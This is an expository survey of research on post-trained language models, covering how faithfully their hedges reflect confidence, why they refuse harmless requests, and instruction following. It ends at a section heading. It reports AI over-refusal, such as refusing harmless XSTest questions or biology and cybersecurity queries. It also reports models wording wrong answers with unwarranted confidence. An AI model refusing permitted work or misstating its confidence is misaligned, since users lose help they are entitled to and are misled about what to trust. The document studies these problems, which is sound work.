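Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the test that most later studies use. It needs two numbers for each claim, both between 0 and 1. To measure confidence, they ask the model the same question 20 more times and take the share of new answers that don't contradict the claim. If a model gives someone's birth year as 1961 and five of the 20 new answers give other years, its confidence is 0.75. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim, judging only by how the answer is worded. A second language model estimates it. Then

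faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

A plain average of this score would favour models that are usually confident, because a model that never hedges would get a score equal to its average confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bands of confidence, average the scores within each band, then average across the bands. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). It is 1 when wording matches confidence at every level.

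A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 on every answer, so its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 over the bands. A model that fully hedges every answer has a decisiveness of 0, so its faithfulness is one minus its confidence, which also averages 0.5. Both fail equally on this measure because their wording doesn't change with their confidence.

A model whose wording doesn't depend on its confidence can score above 0.5 under the formula, although Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of such a model. In the table, C is the model's confidence.

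| Habit | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 1 | 0.50 |
| Disowns every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| Says "maybe" every time | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Always sounds 0.3 too sure | C + 0.3, at most 1 | about 0.75 |
| Matches wording to confidence | C | 1 |

If a model says "maybe" in every answer, readers can't use its hedges to judge which answers to trust. A model that always sounds too sure, but still words most of its less confident answers more weakly, gets about the same cMFG score. A cMFG of 0.75 or less is therefore not enough on its own to determine whether a model's hedges follow its confidence.

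### Where the reluctance to hedge comes from

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared training stages by counting expressions of certainty and doubt in models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They varied the instructions, often asking the model to show how certain it was. The RLHF versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", than of doubt. The base versions of both, and the SFT version of GPT-3, used more expressions of doubt. This suggests that the preference stage caused the shift, but the counts only describe average wording and don't show whether it matched each model's actual confidence.

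To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues used an open reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident wording 0.82 and doubtful wording −1.86. Yet the people whose judgements trained that reward model had not preferred confident wording, which was slightly more common in the answers they rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). Doubtful wording was also more common in rejected answers (5.02% against 4.47%).

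The raters' dislike of doubt was mild, but the reward model scored doubtful wording almost six points below plain wording. With the KL weight of 0.1 used in earlier examples, RLHF on that reward would nearly eliminate hedges. Confident wording lost fewer points than doubtful wording, which may explain why the RLHF models chose certainty when the prompt asked for some marker. The replies tested were stock phrases such as "I think it's", so the penalty on a full answer may differ.

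Newer reward models still penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues used, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues then removed the direction in each reward model's internal state that separates hedged answers from direct ones. After this change, every model scored direct wording higher on questions where it could pick the right answer, and hedged wording higher where it couldn't. So a general penalty on hedging had been hiding a preference that varied with the question.

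When a model leaves out hedges, readers take its plain statements as confident ones. Zhou and colleagues ran a trivia game in which 25 participants saw the opening words of an AI's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements marked as certain.

### Was the link there before tuning?

In the 2024 test by Yona and colleagues, five tuned models from Google and OpenAI scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. None hedged without being told to, even when their repeated answers disagreed. The prompt asked for at most one sentence, which may have discouraged hedging. When it also asked the models to hedge when unsure, the highest score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets. But the models often hedged answers they repeated consistently and stated inconsistent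 ones firmly.

The test did not include untuned versions of these models. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) included base models and the Tulu 3 checkpoints, which start from Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives average cMFG over ten datasets, first with no instruction to hedge and then with the best of several instructions. The last column is the rank correlation, across datasets, between a model's average confidence and its average decisiveness.

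| Model | No instruction | Best instruction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Tulu 3 after RL with verifiable rewards | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Meta's tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.09 |

The base model's words already matched its confidence poorly before preference training, as measured by cMFG. With no instruction, it scored 0.47, below Meta's tuned version but above all three Tulu 3 checkpoints. In the Tulu 3 series, the score dropped during SFT, and DPO left it at 0.40. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may help models follow instructions to hedge, but the gains from stage to stage are only 0.01 or 0.02.

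The correlations, by contrast, are consistent with flattening. The base model worded its answers more firmly on datasets where it was more confident, but this link was weaker after SFT and had disappeared after DPO. The evidence is thin because it compares averages for whole datasets rather than individual questions, and because the base version of Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no correlation to begin with (0.14). The base model's hedging may also have depended more on the subject than on its confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that the frequency of hedges in pretraining text varies by domain, so a model that imitates each domain's style would hedge more on some datasets regardless of its confidence.

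### Hedging by default and on request

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared how confidently answers were worded with whether they were right. They trained a small network on people's ratings of hedged sentences, used it to score the confidence of each answer's wording, and computed ECE and AUROC from those scores as they would from probabilities. Here, AUROC is the chance that a right answer sounds surer than a wrong one. The results below are for SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, before and after adding an instruction to hedge when uncertain.

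| Model | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.54 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 → 0.70 | 0.30 → 0.19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.48 → 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.47 → 0.47 |

By default, the wording of GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. One added instruction made Claude's wording a good guide to whether its answers were right. Its weights hadn't changed, so the model must already have had information about which answers were doubtful. The same instruction barely helped GPT-5. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence when computing AUROC, so some of the gains may come from models declining more questions rather than hedging better.

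Default hedging had not improved much in five open models tested in May 2026. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found that the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedges therefore carried some information about whether an answer was right, but the AUROC was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

The team also removed a key detail from each question, so "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they had to guess who the question was about, but they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.3% for the complete questions, a difference that is not statistically significant. This is a direct test of input sensitivity, and apart from the requests for clarification, the models'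 wording hardly changed. All five were finished models, so the result doesn't show which training stage is responsible.

One objection to all these tests is that they assume models use hedges as people do. If a model said "perhaps" only when it was 90% sure, a reader could learn what it meant by the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistent meanings in 13 models by averaging each model's confidence when it used a given hedge. The averages for different hedges were close together and changed from one task to another.

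The ranking of hedges from least to most confident seemed stable across tasks mainly because the comparison counted using no hedge as one of the options. Without that option, the correlation between the rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether these models hedge is therefore more informative than which hedge they choose.

### Teaching a model to hedge from its own samples

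If a model's repeated answers reveal its confidence, developers can use them to write training examples. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their version Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). It builds each example in five steps:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Split the answer into separate claims.
3. Measure the model's confidence in each claim by checking how many other answers to the same question contradict it.
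4. Look up a matching hedge, such as "possible" for confidence between 0.40 and 0.55 or "very likely" between 0.80 and 0.90.
5. Write the hedge into the answer, or add it in a separate sentence at the end.

They did this for ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, skipping the second step because nearly every answer contained only one claim. They then trained the model on the results with ordinary SFT. The method doesn't require correct answers, and it keeps the model's wrong answers in the training data, hedged according to how consistently the model gave them.

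Three tuned models started with cMFG scores of 0.52 or 0.53 on PopQA, the question set used for training. Instructions to hedge raised the scores to 0.55–0.59, and FUT with the hedge inside the sentence raised them to 0.71–0.79. One of them, OLMo 2 13B, scored 0.78 on new PopQA questions and 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. Its accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points, and it gave nearly the same mix of answers as before.

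The cMFG of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a constant "maybe" would score, but it still shows that the hedges follow confidence, because FUT models vary their hedges. On PopQA, the model called 34% of its answers "impossible", 7% "possible" and 8% "very likely". If it had used hedges in these proportions regardless of its confidence, its cMFG would have been about 0.63.

The sentences can be strange, though. When ten samples give ten different directors for a film, confidence in each is very low, so the trained model may name one and add that it is almost impossible that they directed it, whereas a person that unsure would just say they didn't know.

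### Rewarding a model for judging itself

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first teach the model to state its confidence as a number, and deal with the wording afterwards. After supervised fine-tuning on the output format, the model writes several answers to each question and gives every sentence a confidence score. The reward is higher when these scores match the confidence measured from repeated answers, and it also includes terms for correctness, calibration and format. Training uses GRPO, with each answer's advantage calculated as its reward minus the average reward for its question.

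The new part is that the model also estimates what share of its confidence scores are accurate. Its self-judgement is graded as

Z = 1 − (estimated share − actual share)²

If an answer's confidence scores are better than average for its question, training multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + Z, where Z is higher the better the model estimates what share of its scores are accurate. If three of four scores are accurate, an estimate of 0.75 gives a Z of 1 and a multiplier of 2, while an estimate of 0.25 gives a Z of 0.75 and a multiplier of 1.75. Training thus favours answers with accurate confidence scores and a good estimate of that accuracy. Finally, a second language model rewrites the answers, replacing the numbers with suitable hedges.

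Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets, including some on mathematics and science. The table uses their revised version of cMFG, which depends less than the original on how a model's confidence is distributed.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model as released | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| FUT | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-judgement | 0.77 | 0.51 |
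| Reinforcement learning with self-judgement | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Same, with numbers rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With a prompt that asked for honest uncertainty, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The trained Llama and Qwen models also matched their stated confidence to their measured confidence about equally well at low and high levels, which they could not have done by always answering "maybe". It is less clear how much the self-judgement contributed, because reinforcement learning without it produced most of the improvement for Llama but none for Qwen.

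### Did the signal survive post-training?

Both methods started from finished assistants and took their confidence targets from those assistants' own answers. The assistants' repeated answers therefore still varied with the information they had, although their default wording did not. After training, a single answer could express a level of confidence that had previously taken many samples to detect. The results on other question sets make it unlikely that the models just memorised which training questions were hard. These results and the gains from a one-line instruction are good evidence that much of the failure comes from how tuned models word their answers, not from missing information.

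These results don't show that post-training left the information intact, because neither study applied its method to a base model to see how much signal there was to begin with. Reinforcement learning also taught the models more than how to report their confidence. Llama's accuracy rose from 31% to 41%, partly because the reward included correctness.

More importantly, the test measures confidence by repetition, and tuning can make a model repeat itself. In Liu (2026), *The Alignment Tax*, a tuned model's ten answers all had the same meaning on 40% of TruthfulQA questions, by one way of grouping answers. On those questions, repetition couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), but the entropy of the word fragments still could, slightly (0.60). The test would give a perfect score to a model that always repeats the same mistake and states it firmly. Huang and colleagues found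 that confident errors became more common at each stage of the Tulu 3 series, so hedges that match a tuned model's confidence can still mislead readers.

### What readers take a hedge to mean

The test also assumes that each hedge corresponds to one level of confidence, but readers interpret the same hedge differently. Tao and colleagues point out that one person could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%. They collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences and kept only the ones close to the average that their most careful raters gave for each level of confidence, which was about a quarter of them. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others reflected real disagreement, so their network's scores probably make hedges look more precise than they are. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead represents the meaning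 of a hedge as a spread of probabilities.

Confidently worded wrong answers can also make readers worse at interpreting accurate hedges. In another version of the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues had the AI give five such answers among the first 20 questions. Participants then relied on answers worded with doubt 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the control version, although every answer worded with doubt was wrong.

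Some cautious wording warns of harm rather than expressing doubt. A model can be certain that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas and still add a warning. A test that counted that warning as a hedge would wrongly mark the model as underconfident. Sadi and colleagues avoided this by recording safety caveats separately from expressions of uncertainty, using 50 harmless questions about safety. The models were no less likely to add a caveat when the user claimed to be a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Whether that is a failure to adapt depends on how much a model should trust a claim it can't check, and a physician who knows the danger loses little by reading the warning again.

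## Do models refuse by the wording of a request or by its meaning?

Complaints that a model's refusals are too uniform can mean that it refuses harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, or only that it words every refusal the same way. The first is a loss of sensitivity to the input.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that a model can word its refusals alike without refusing many harmless requests, or refuse many harmless requests in varied language. GPT-4 used the same short apology in nearly all its refusals, but it refused 97.5% of the dangerous requests in the test and only 6.4% of the harmless ones. Llama 2 often refused at length and in varied language. With Meta's original system prompt, it refused nearly every dangerous request but also 38% of the harmless ones, which researchers call false refusals.

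### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

XSTest contains 250 harmless questions of ten types. Some use a word that also has a dangerous meaning, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others are about violence in video games, sensitive historical events or the private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues made small edits to these questions to produce 200 dangerous counterparts. For example, they changed a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. Three of the researchers labelled the models' answers by hand.

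If n(x) is 1 for a request that a model should refuse and 0 for one it should answer, the slope of the fitted line is the refusal rate on the first kind of request minus the refusal rate on the second. The table counts only full refusals.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests refused | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% | 0.84 |
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 0.62 |
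| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 0.91 |

Adding safety instructions to the prompt made both Llama 2 and Mistral refuse more requests, both harmless and dangerous. The slope fell for Llama 2, which already refused almost every dangerous request, and rose for Mistral, which had refused few. The log-odds of refusal rose by about 1.3 for harmless requests and 1.6 for dangerous ones in Llama 2, and by about 2.6 and 3.1 in Mistral. These figures are rough because some of the rates depend on one or two answers, but they suggest that a nearly uniform increase in the log-odds can make a model better or worse in practice at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, depending on how often it refused before.

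Röttger and colleagues attribute false refusals to what they call lexical overfitting. If "killing" appears mostly in dangerous requests during training, a model can learn to refuse whenever it sees the word. They couldn't check this for Llama 2, because Meta hasn't published the training data. Some of the answers also suggest a different problem. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context, even though it usually recognised the context. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to help with killing "whether in a video game or in real life".

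### When every refusal starts the same way

Stock refusals in the training data can make a model worse at telling requests apart. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by changing only the refusals in the training data. They trained four base models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 dangerous requests with refusals.

Most refusals in Kim and Kim's source dataset start with a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then give a reason. Kim and Kim had a language model rewrite the refusals into several versions, for example with only the stock sentence or only the reason. They also varied how specific the reason was. For a request about making counterfeit money, a specific reason was that counterfeiting is illegal, while a generic one was that "this kind of behavior" is illegal.

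The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after each kind of training. OKTest is another set of harmless questions with alarming words. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests. On the harmless sets, the judge counted partial refusals as refusals.

| Refusals in the training data | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
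|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stock sentence only | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Reason only | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Reason only, generic | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Reason only, naming the request | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reason | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

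Removing the stock sentence from the training data, and keeping only the reasons, raised one model's compliance with harmless XSTest questions from 39% to 71%. The model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon when trained on both parts, but gave instructions when trained on the reasons alone. Compliance in the other three models rose from 37–49% to 65–75%.

Varying the stock sentence recovered half of the difference on XSTest, which is direct evidence that uniform training answers contribute to false refusals. "Thank you for asking!" did almost as much damage as the stock refusal, although it is not a refusal. A likely explanation is that any fixed opening becomes a label for dangerous requests. The model must choose whether to use that label before it writes anything else, and in the training examples a few alarming words in the request are usually enough to choose correctly. Moving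 the stock sentence to the end of the refusal raised compliance on XSTest to 60%, which fits this explanation.

Kim and Kim also blanked out the words of each question one at a time to see which most affected the model's uncertainty about how to begin its answer. After training on reasons alone, the most influential words reflected what the question was about in 78 of the 79 XSTest questions they inspected. After training on both parts, this was true of only seven. In 48 questions the most influential words were alarming ones, and in the remaining 24 they carried little meaning.

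In a further experiment, the stock sentence appeared only in refusals of requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%, and most other questions were unaffected. The result for "money" is less clear. Compliance with questions containing it fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other four words was chosen. With 50 questions per word, the difference between 36% and 42% is only three questions.

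Answer length doesn't explain the main result. Even when the reasons were cut to one sentence, about as long as the stock sentence, they still led to far fewer false refusals. The result also held in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 safety examples.

Some of the improvement could still be a general increase in willingness to answer. When training used reasons alone, the odds that Llama-3.1-8B would answer a harmless XSTest question rose 3.8-fold. If the odds of answering harmful requests had risen by the same factor, compliance with them would have gone from 2% to about 7%. Actual compliance stayed at 2% on AdvBench but reached 6% on MaliciousInstruct. The Gemma-2-9B results are better evidence that the model became better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones, because its compliance with XSTest questions rose from 44% to 68% without any increase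 on either harmful set.

All this training was supervised, so the results show that example answers alone can make refusals depend on surface wording, but not whether preference fine-tuning makes the problem better or worse. Kim and Kim also found the effect without any training, when they put two example refusals in the prompt of a base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 81% of harmless XSTest questions when the examples gave only reasons, and 52% when they also included stock sentences.

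### How dangerous examples affect harmless requests

False refusals can persist even when the training data includes helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by examining the hidden states of tuned models and how each training example changes the weights.

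In plots of Llama-2-7B-Chat's hidden states, dangerous requests and harmless lookalikes formed distinguishable groups around layer 13 of 32, then increasingly overlapped in later layers. The model therefore seems to separate the requests partway through and lose some of that separation before it answers. But the plots show only the main directions of variation, so the later layers may still separate the requests in directions the plots leave out.

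The training argument concerns gradients, the vectors that specify how to change a model's weights to make a target answer more likely. For a harmless request x, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. A small training step on dangerous examples changes m by approximately

η·⟨g_refuse − g_help, ḡ⟩

Here ḡ is the average gradient from the dangerous examples, η is the step size, and g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for teaching the model to refuse x and to answer it. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is larger when two vectors point in more similar directions. Chen and colleagues found that gradients from dangerous examples were more similar to g_refuse than to g_help. Learning to refuse a dangerous request should therefore make the model more likely to refuse its harmless lookalike, even though no training example includes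 that refusal.

Gradients from dangerous examples also resembled one another, so their effects add up, while gradients from ordinary requests and lookalikes varied more. Chen and colleagues note that refusals are often highly repetitive, which would link their account to Kim and Kim's results on stock sentences. Supervised training is enough to produce the effect, as with the shared shifts in hidden states described earlier.

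Their remedy removes the part of each lookalike's gradient that lies along the main directions shared by the dangerous examples. It also adds a loss term that keeps the two kinds of request apart in the final layer. They trained on 500 examples, including 100 lookalikes, and compared the results with ordinary SFT on the same data. On OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 26% of requests before this training, 66% after ordinary SFT and 77% with the remedy. Its safety score on one set of harmful requests was 96% in all three cases.

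For this model, most of the gain came from simply including lookalikes with helpful answers. For Gemma-7B, ordinary SFT lowered compliance from 62% to 58%, while the remedy raised it to 70%. The remedy doesn't change the gradients from dangerous examples, which are the supposed source of the problem, so its success supports the explanation only indirectly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that these gradients are the only cause of false refusals.

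### Refusing from ignorance and refusing from caution

A model may also refuse because it doesn't know the answer, and these refusals seem to share part of their mechanism with safety refusals. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched requests for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. A set might include a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist and another for the private number of a real person, each paired with a similar request that the model should answer.

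Son and colleagues compared a model's average hidden state on requests it should refuse with its average on their answerable counterparts. They used the difference to find one direction for refusals from ignorance and another for refusals from caution. The cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 in the six models tested. In later layers, refusals from ignorance became more closely associated with uncertainty, and refusals from caution with safety and policy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then represents the specific reason.

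The overlap was stronger in one direction. A probe trained to recognise refusals from caution also classified 80% to 86% of the ignorance cases correctly, while a probe trained on ignorance classified only 58% to 63% of the caution cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Because the mechanism is partly shared, training a model to be more cautious could also make it decline more factual questions. Models trained first on safety and then on admitting ignorance lost general ability and gave fewer correct factual answers. Reversing the order largely avoided this.

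Son and colleagues kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. Their results therefore describe how correct refusals arise but can't show whether false refusals arise the same way.

### Partial answers complicate the score

XSTest has become easier for newer models, and for many sensitive requests, it isn't clear whether a model should answer or refuse. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with about 16,000 generated requests. One language model wrote requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless, and another tried to judge whether they were unsafe. The team kept a request only if at least one of several other models refused it. Human annotators then checked the 1,100 test requests.

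The same group of models refused an average of 40% of FalseReject requests and 12% of XSTest requests. In the main comparison of 29 models, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 88%. These rates are weak evidence of how often models refuse in everyday use, because FalseReject selected requests that models tend to refuse. A high score also doesn't show that a model distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones well, since a model that answered everything would get 100%.

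Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a useful safety rate, which includes a third outcome besides refusing and fully answering: a safe partial answer. In this case, the model helps with the harmless reading of the request and leaves out anything dangerous. This counts as a success on both harmless and harmful requests.

Base models were trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on general data, with or without 1,300 FalseReject examples. The table gives the useful safety rate for Llama-3 8B.

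| Training data | FalseReject (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 57% | 100% |
| General instructions plus FalseReject | 99% | 100% |
| Worked reasoning | 97% | 17% |
| Worked reasoning plus FalseReject | 100% | 100% |

Without FalseReject, the model trained on general instructions was too reluctant to help with harmless requests, and the one trained on worked reasoning complied with most harmful ones. Adding FalseReject corrected both faults. However, a model that gave a safe partial answer to every request would also score 100% on both sets. The training answers encourage something close to this, because each one distinguishes the safe and unsafe readings of the request, explains the safe one, advises caution about the other, and then concludes. The near-perfect scores are good evidence of fewer outright refusals, but they don't measure how much the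 answers changed with the request. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues would need to report full answers, partial answers and refusals separately for harmless and harmful requests.

### Rewarding the safe part of an answer

OpenAI adopted partial answers with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, and who could be planning a celebration or building a bomb. A model trained only to comply or refuse has to guess the person's purpose from the wording. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that o3, a model that preceded GPT-5, fully answered a question about igniting fireworks but refused a more threatening-sounding version that asked for the same information.

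The new method begins with SFT on three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

r = h·s

A seriously unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe response gets a higher reward if it does what the user asked or offers a useful alternative. The invented scores below, written as h × s, show how the best response changes with the request.

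| Response | Harmless request | Request with safe and dangerous uses | Clearly malicious request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| General guidance | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |

This reward has no fixed bonus for refusing, so it should make a model more responsive to its input. The reward works only if the scoring models can distinguish between the requests.

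Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, and the rest were ties. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but those two models also differ in many other ways.

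Much of the improvement in helpfulness came from replacing stock refusals with more useful ones, rather than from reducing false refusals. A language model scored helpfulness on a four-point scale, giving a flat refusal 1 point and giving more to a response that explained the risks or suggested alternatives. Scores rose only slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests, but by more than a full point for malicious ones. The new method changed both the SFT stage and the reward, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

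### False refusals in recent models

Recent reports from developers suggest that false refusals are now uncommon on most ordinary sensitive topics but remain a problem in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rarely refuse harmless prompts related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Improvement on both is better evidence that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones than a lower refusal rate alone. Claude Sonnet 5 shows the more familiar trade-off. When Anthropic tested it on cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

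Outside tests of Fable 5 found much more frequent interruptions in technical subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the older Claude Opus 4.8 had to take over from Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another testing firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

These interruptions may come from classifiers, separate models that Anthropic uses to screen for dangerous content, rather than from how it trained the main model to respond. A classifier can block a request the main model would have answered. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepted some blocking of harmless cybersecurity requests to leave a wider safety margin, though it reports fewer mistaken blocks than when Fable 5 launched. For biology, Anthropic rewrote its definitions of allowed and blocked content, described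 harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which it says now blocks far fewer harmless requests.

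## Does tuning make models follow instructions and context better or worse?

Most requests raise no question of safety, and the user simply wants the model to do what the prompt says. The case that tuning does not make models less sensitive to the input is strongest for these requests. Given "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", as if it were writing a list of requests. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to compare answers from the base model Llama-2-7B with those from a version trained on about a thousand instructions and answers. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons. Responding to one prompt with a recipe and the next with a biography, as each requires, is the most useful kind of input sensitivity, and base models do it unreliably. RLHF can improve it further,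 as Kirk and colleagues found with unfamiliar multi-step instructions.

This doesn't show which stage of tuning causes the improvement, or whether tuning creates the link between request and answer or only makes an existing link visible.

### Constraints that a program can check

IFEval and IFBench test whether a model's response meets explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a format. Ettinger and colleagues ran both on successive checkpoints of Olmo 3. The table gives the scores in percent. For Think 32B, the last score comes from an extended run of reinforcement learning.

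| Olmo 3 model | IFEval: SFT → DPO → RL | IFBench: SFT → DPO → RL |
|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 30.0 → 28.3 → 41.6 |
| Instruct 7B | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.8 | 27.4 → 29.3 → 32.3 |
| Think 32B | 83.7 → 82.3 → 93.8 | 37.0 → 34.4 → 68.1 |
| Instruct 32B | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 |

DPO changed IFEval scores by at most two points, lowering them in three of the four models. On IFBench, it raised scores for the Instruct models and lowered them for the Think models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) tested the 7B Think model separately and found a larger drop on IFEval, from 81.9 to 77.3, but this was based on a single run.

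Reinforcement learning raised all eight scores. This stage included tens of thousands of prompts with up to five constraints each, and an answer was rewarded only if it met every constraint. Some of the constraints were of the same kinds that IFEval uses, so part of the gain on IFEval comes from training on similar tasks. IFBench tests constraints the models had not been trained on, so the rise from 34.4 to 68.1 on that test is more impressive.

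The small losses under DPO may come from the answers used in training rather than from learning from preferences. In an experiment on an earlier 7B checkpoint, DPO lowered the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2, but SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered it almost as much, to 76.0. The data also matters a great deal during SFT. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 reasoning examples, it scored 35.7 on IFEval, and adding examples with checkable constraints raised that to 70.4.

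Preference training instead raised scores on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the responses. DPO took the 7B Instruct model from 21.8 to 43.3 and the 32B one from 42.2 to 69.7. Scores from a judge and scores on instruction-following tests can even move in opposite directions. The extended run that raised Think 32B's IFBench score by 20 points lowered its AlpacaEval score by five. A large gain in a judge's scores is therefore poor evidence that a model follows instructions better.

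These constraints differ too much for a model to satisfy most of them through one fixed habit, so high scores are good evidence that finished models respond to explicit requests about length and format. They are weaker evidence about tone, which a program can't easily check, and no evidence about needs that the user leaves unstated.

### Training on answers without their questions

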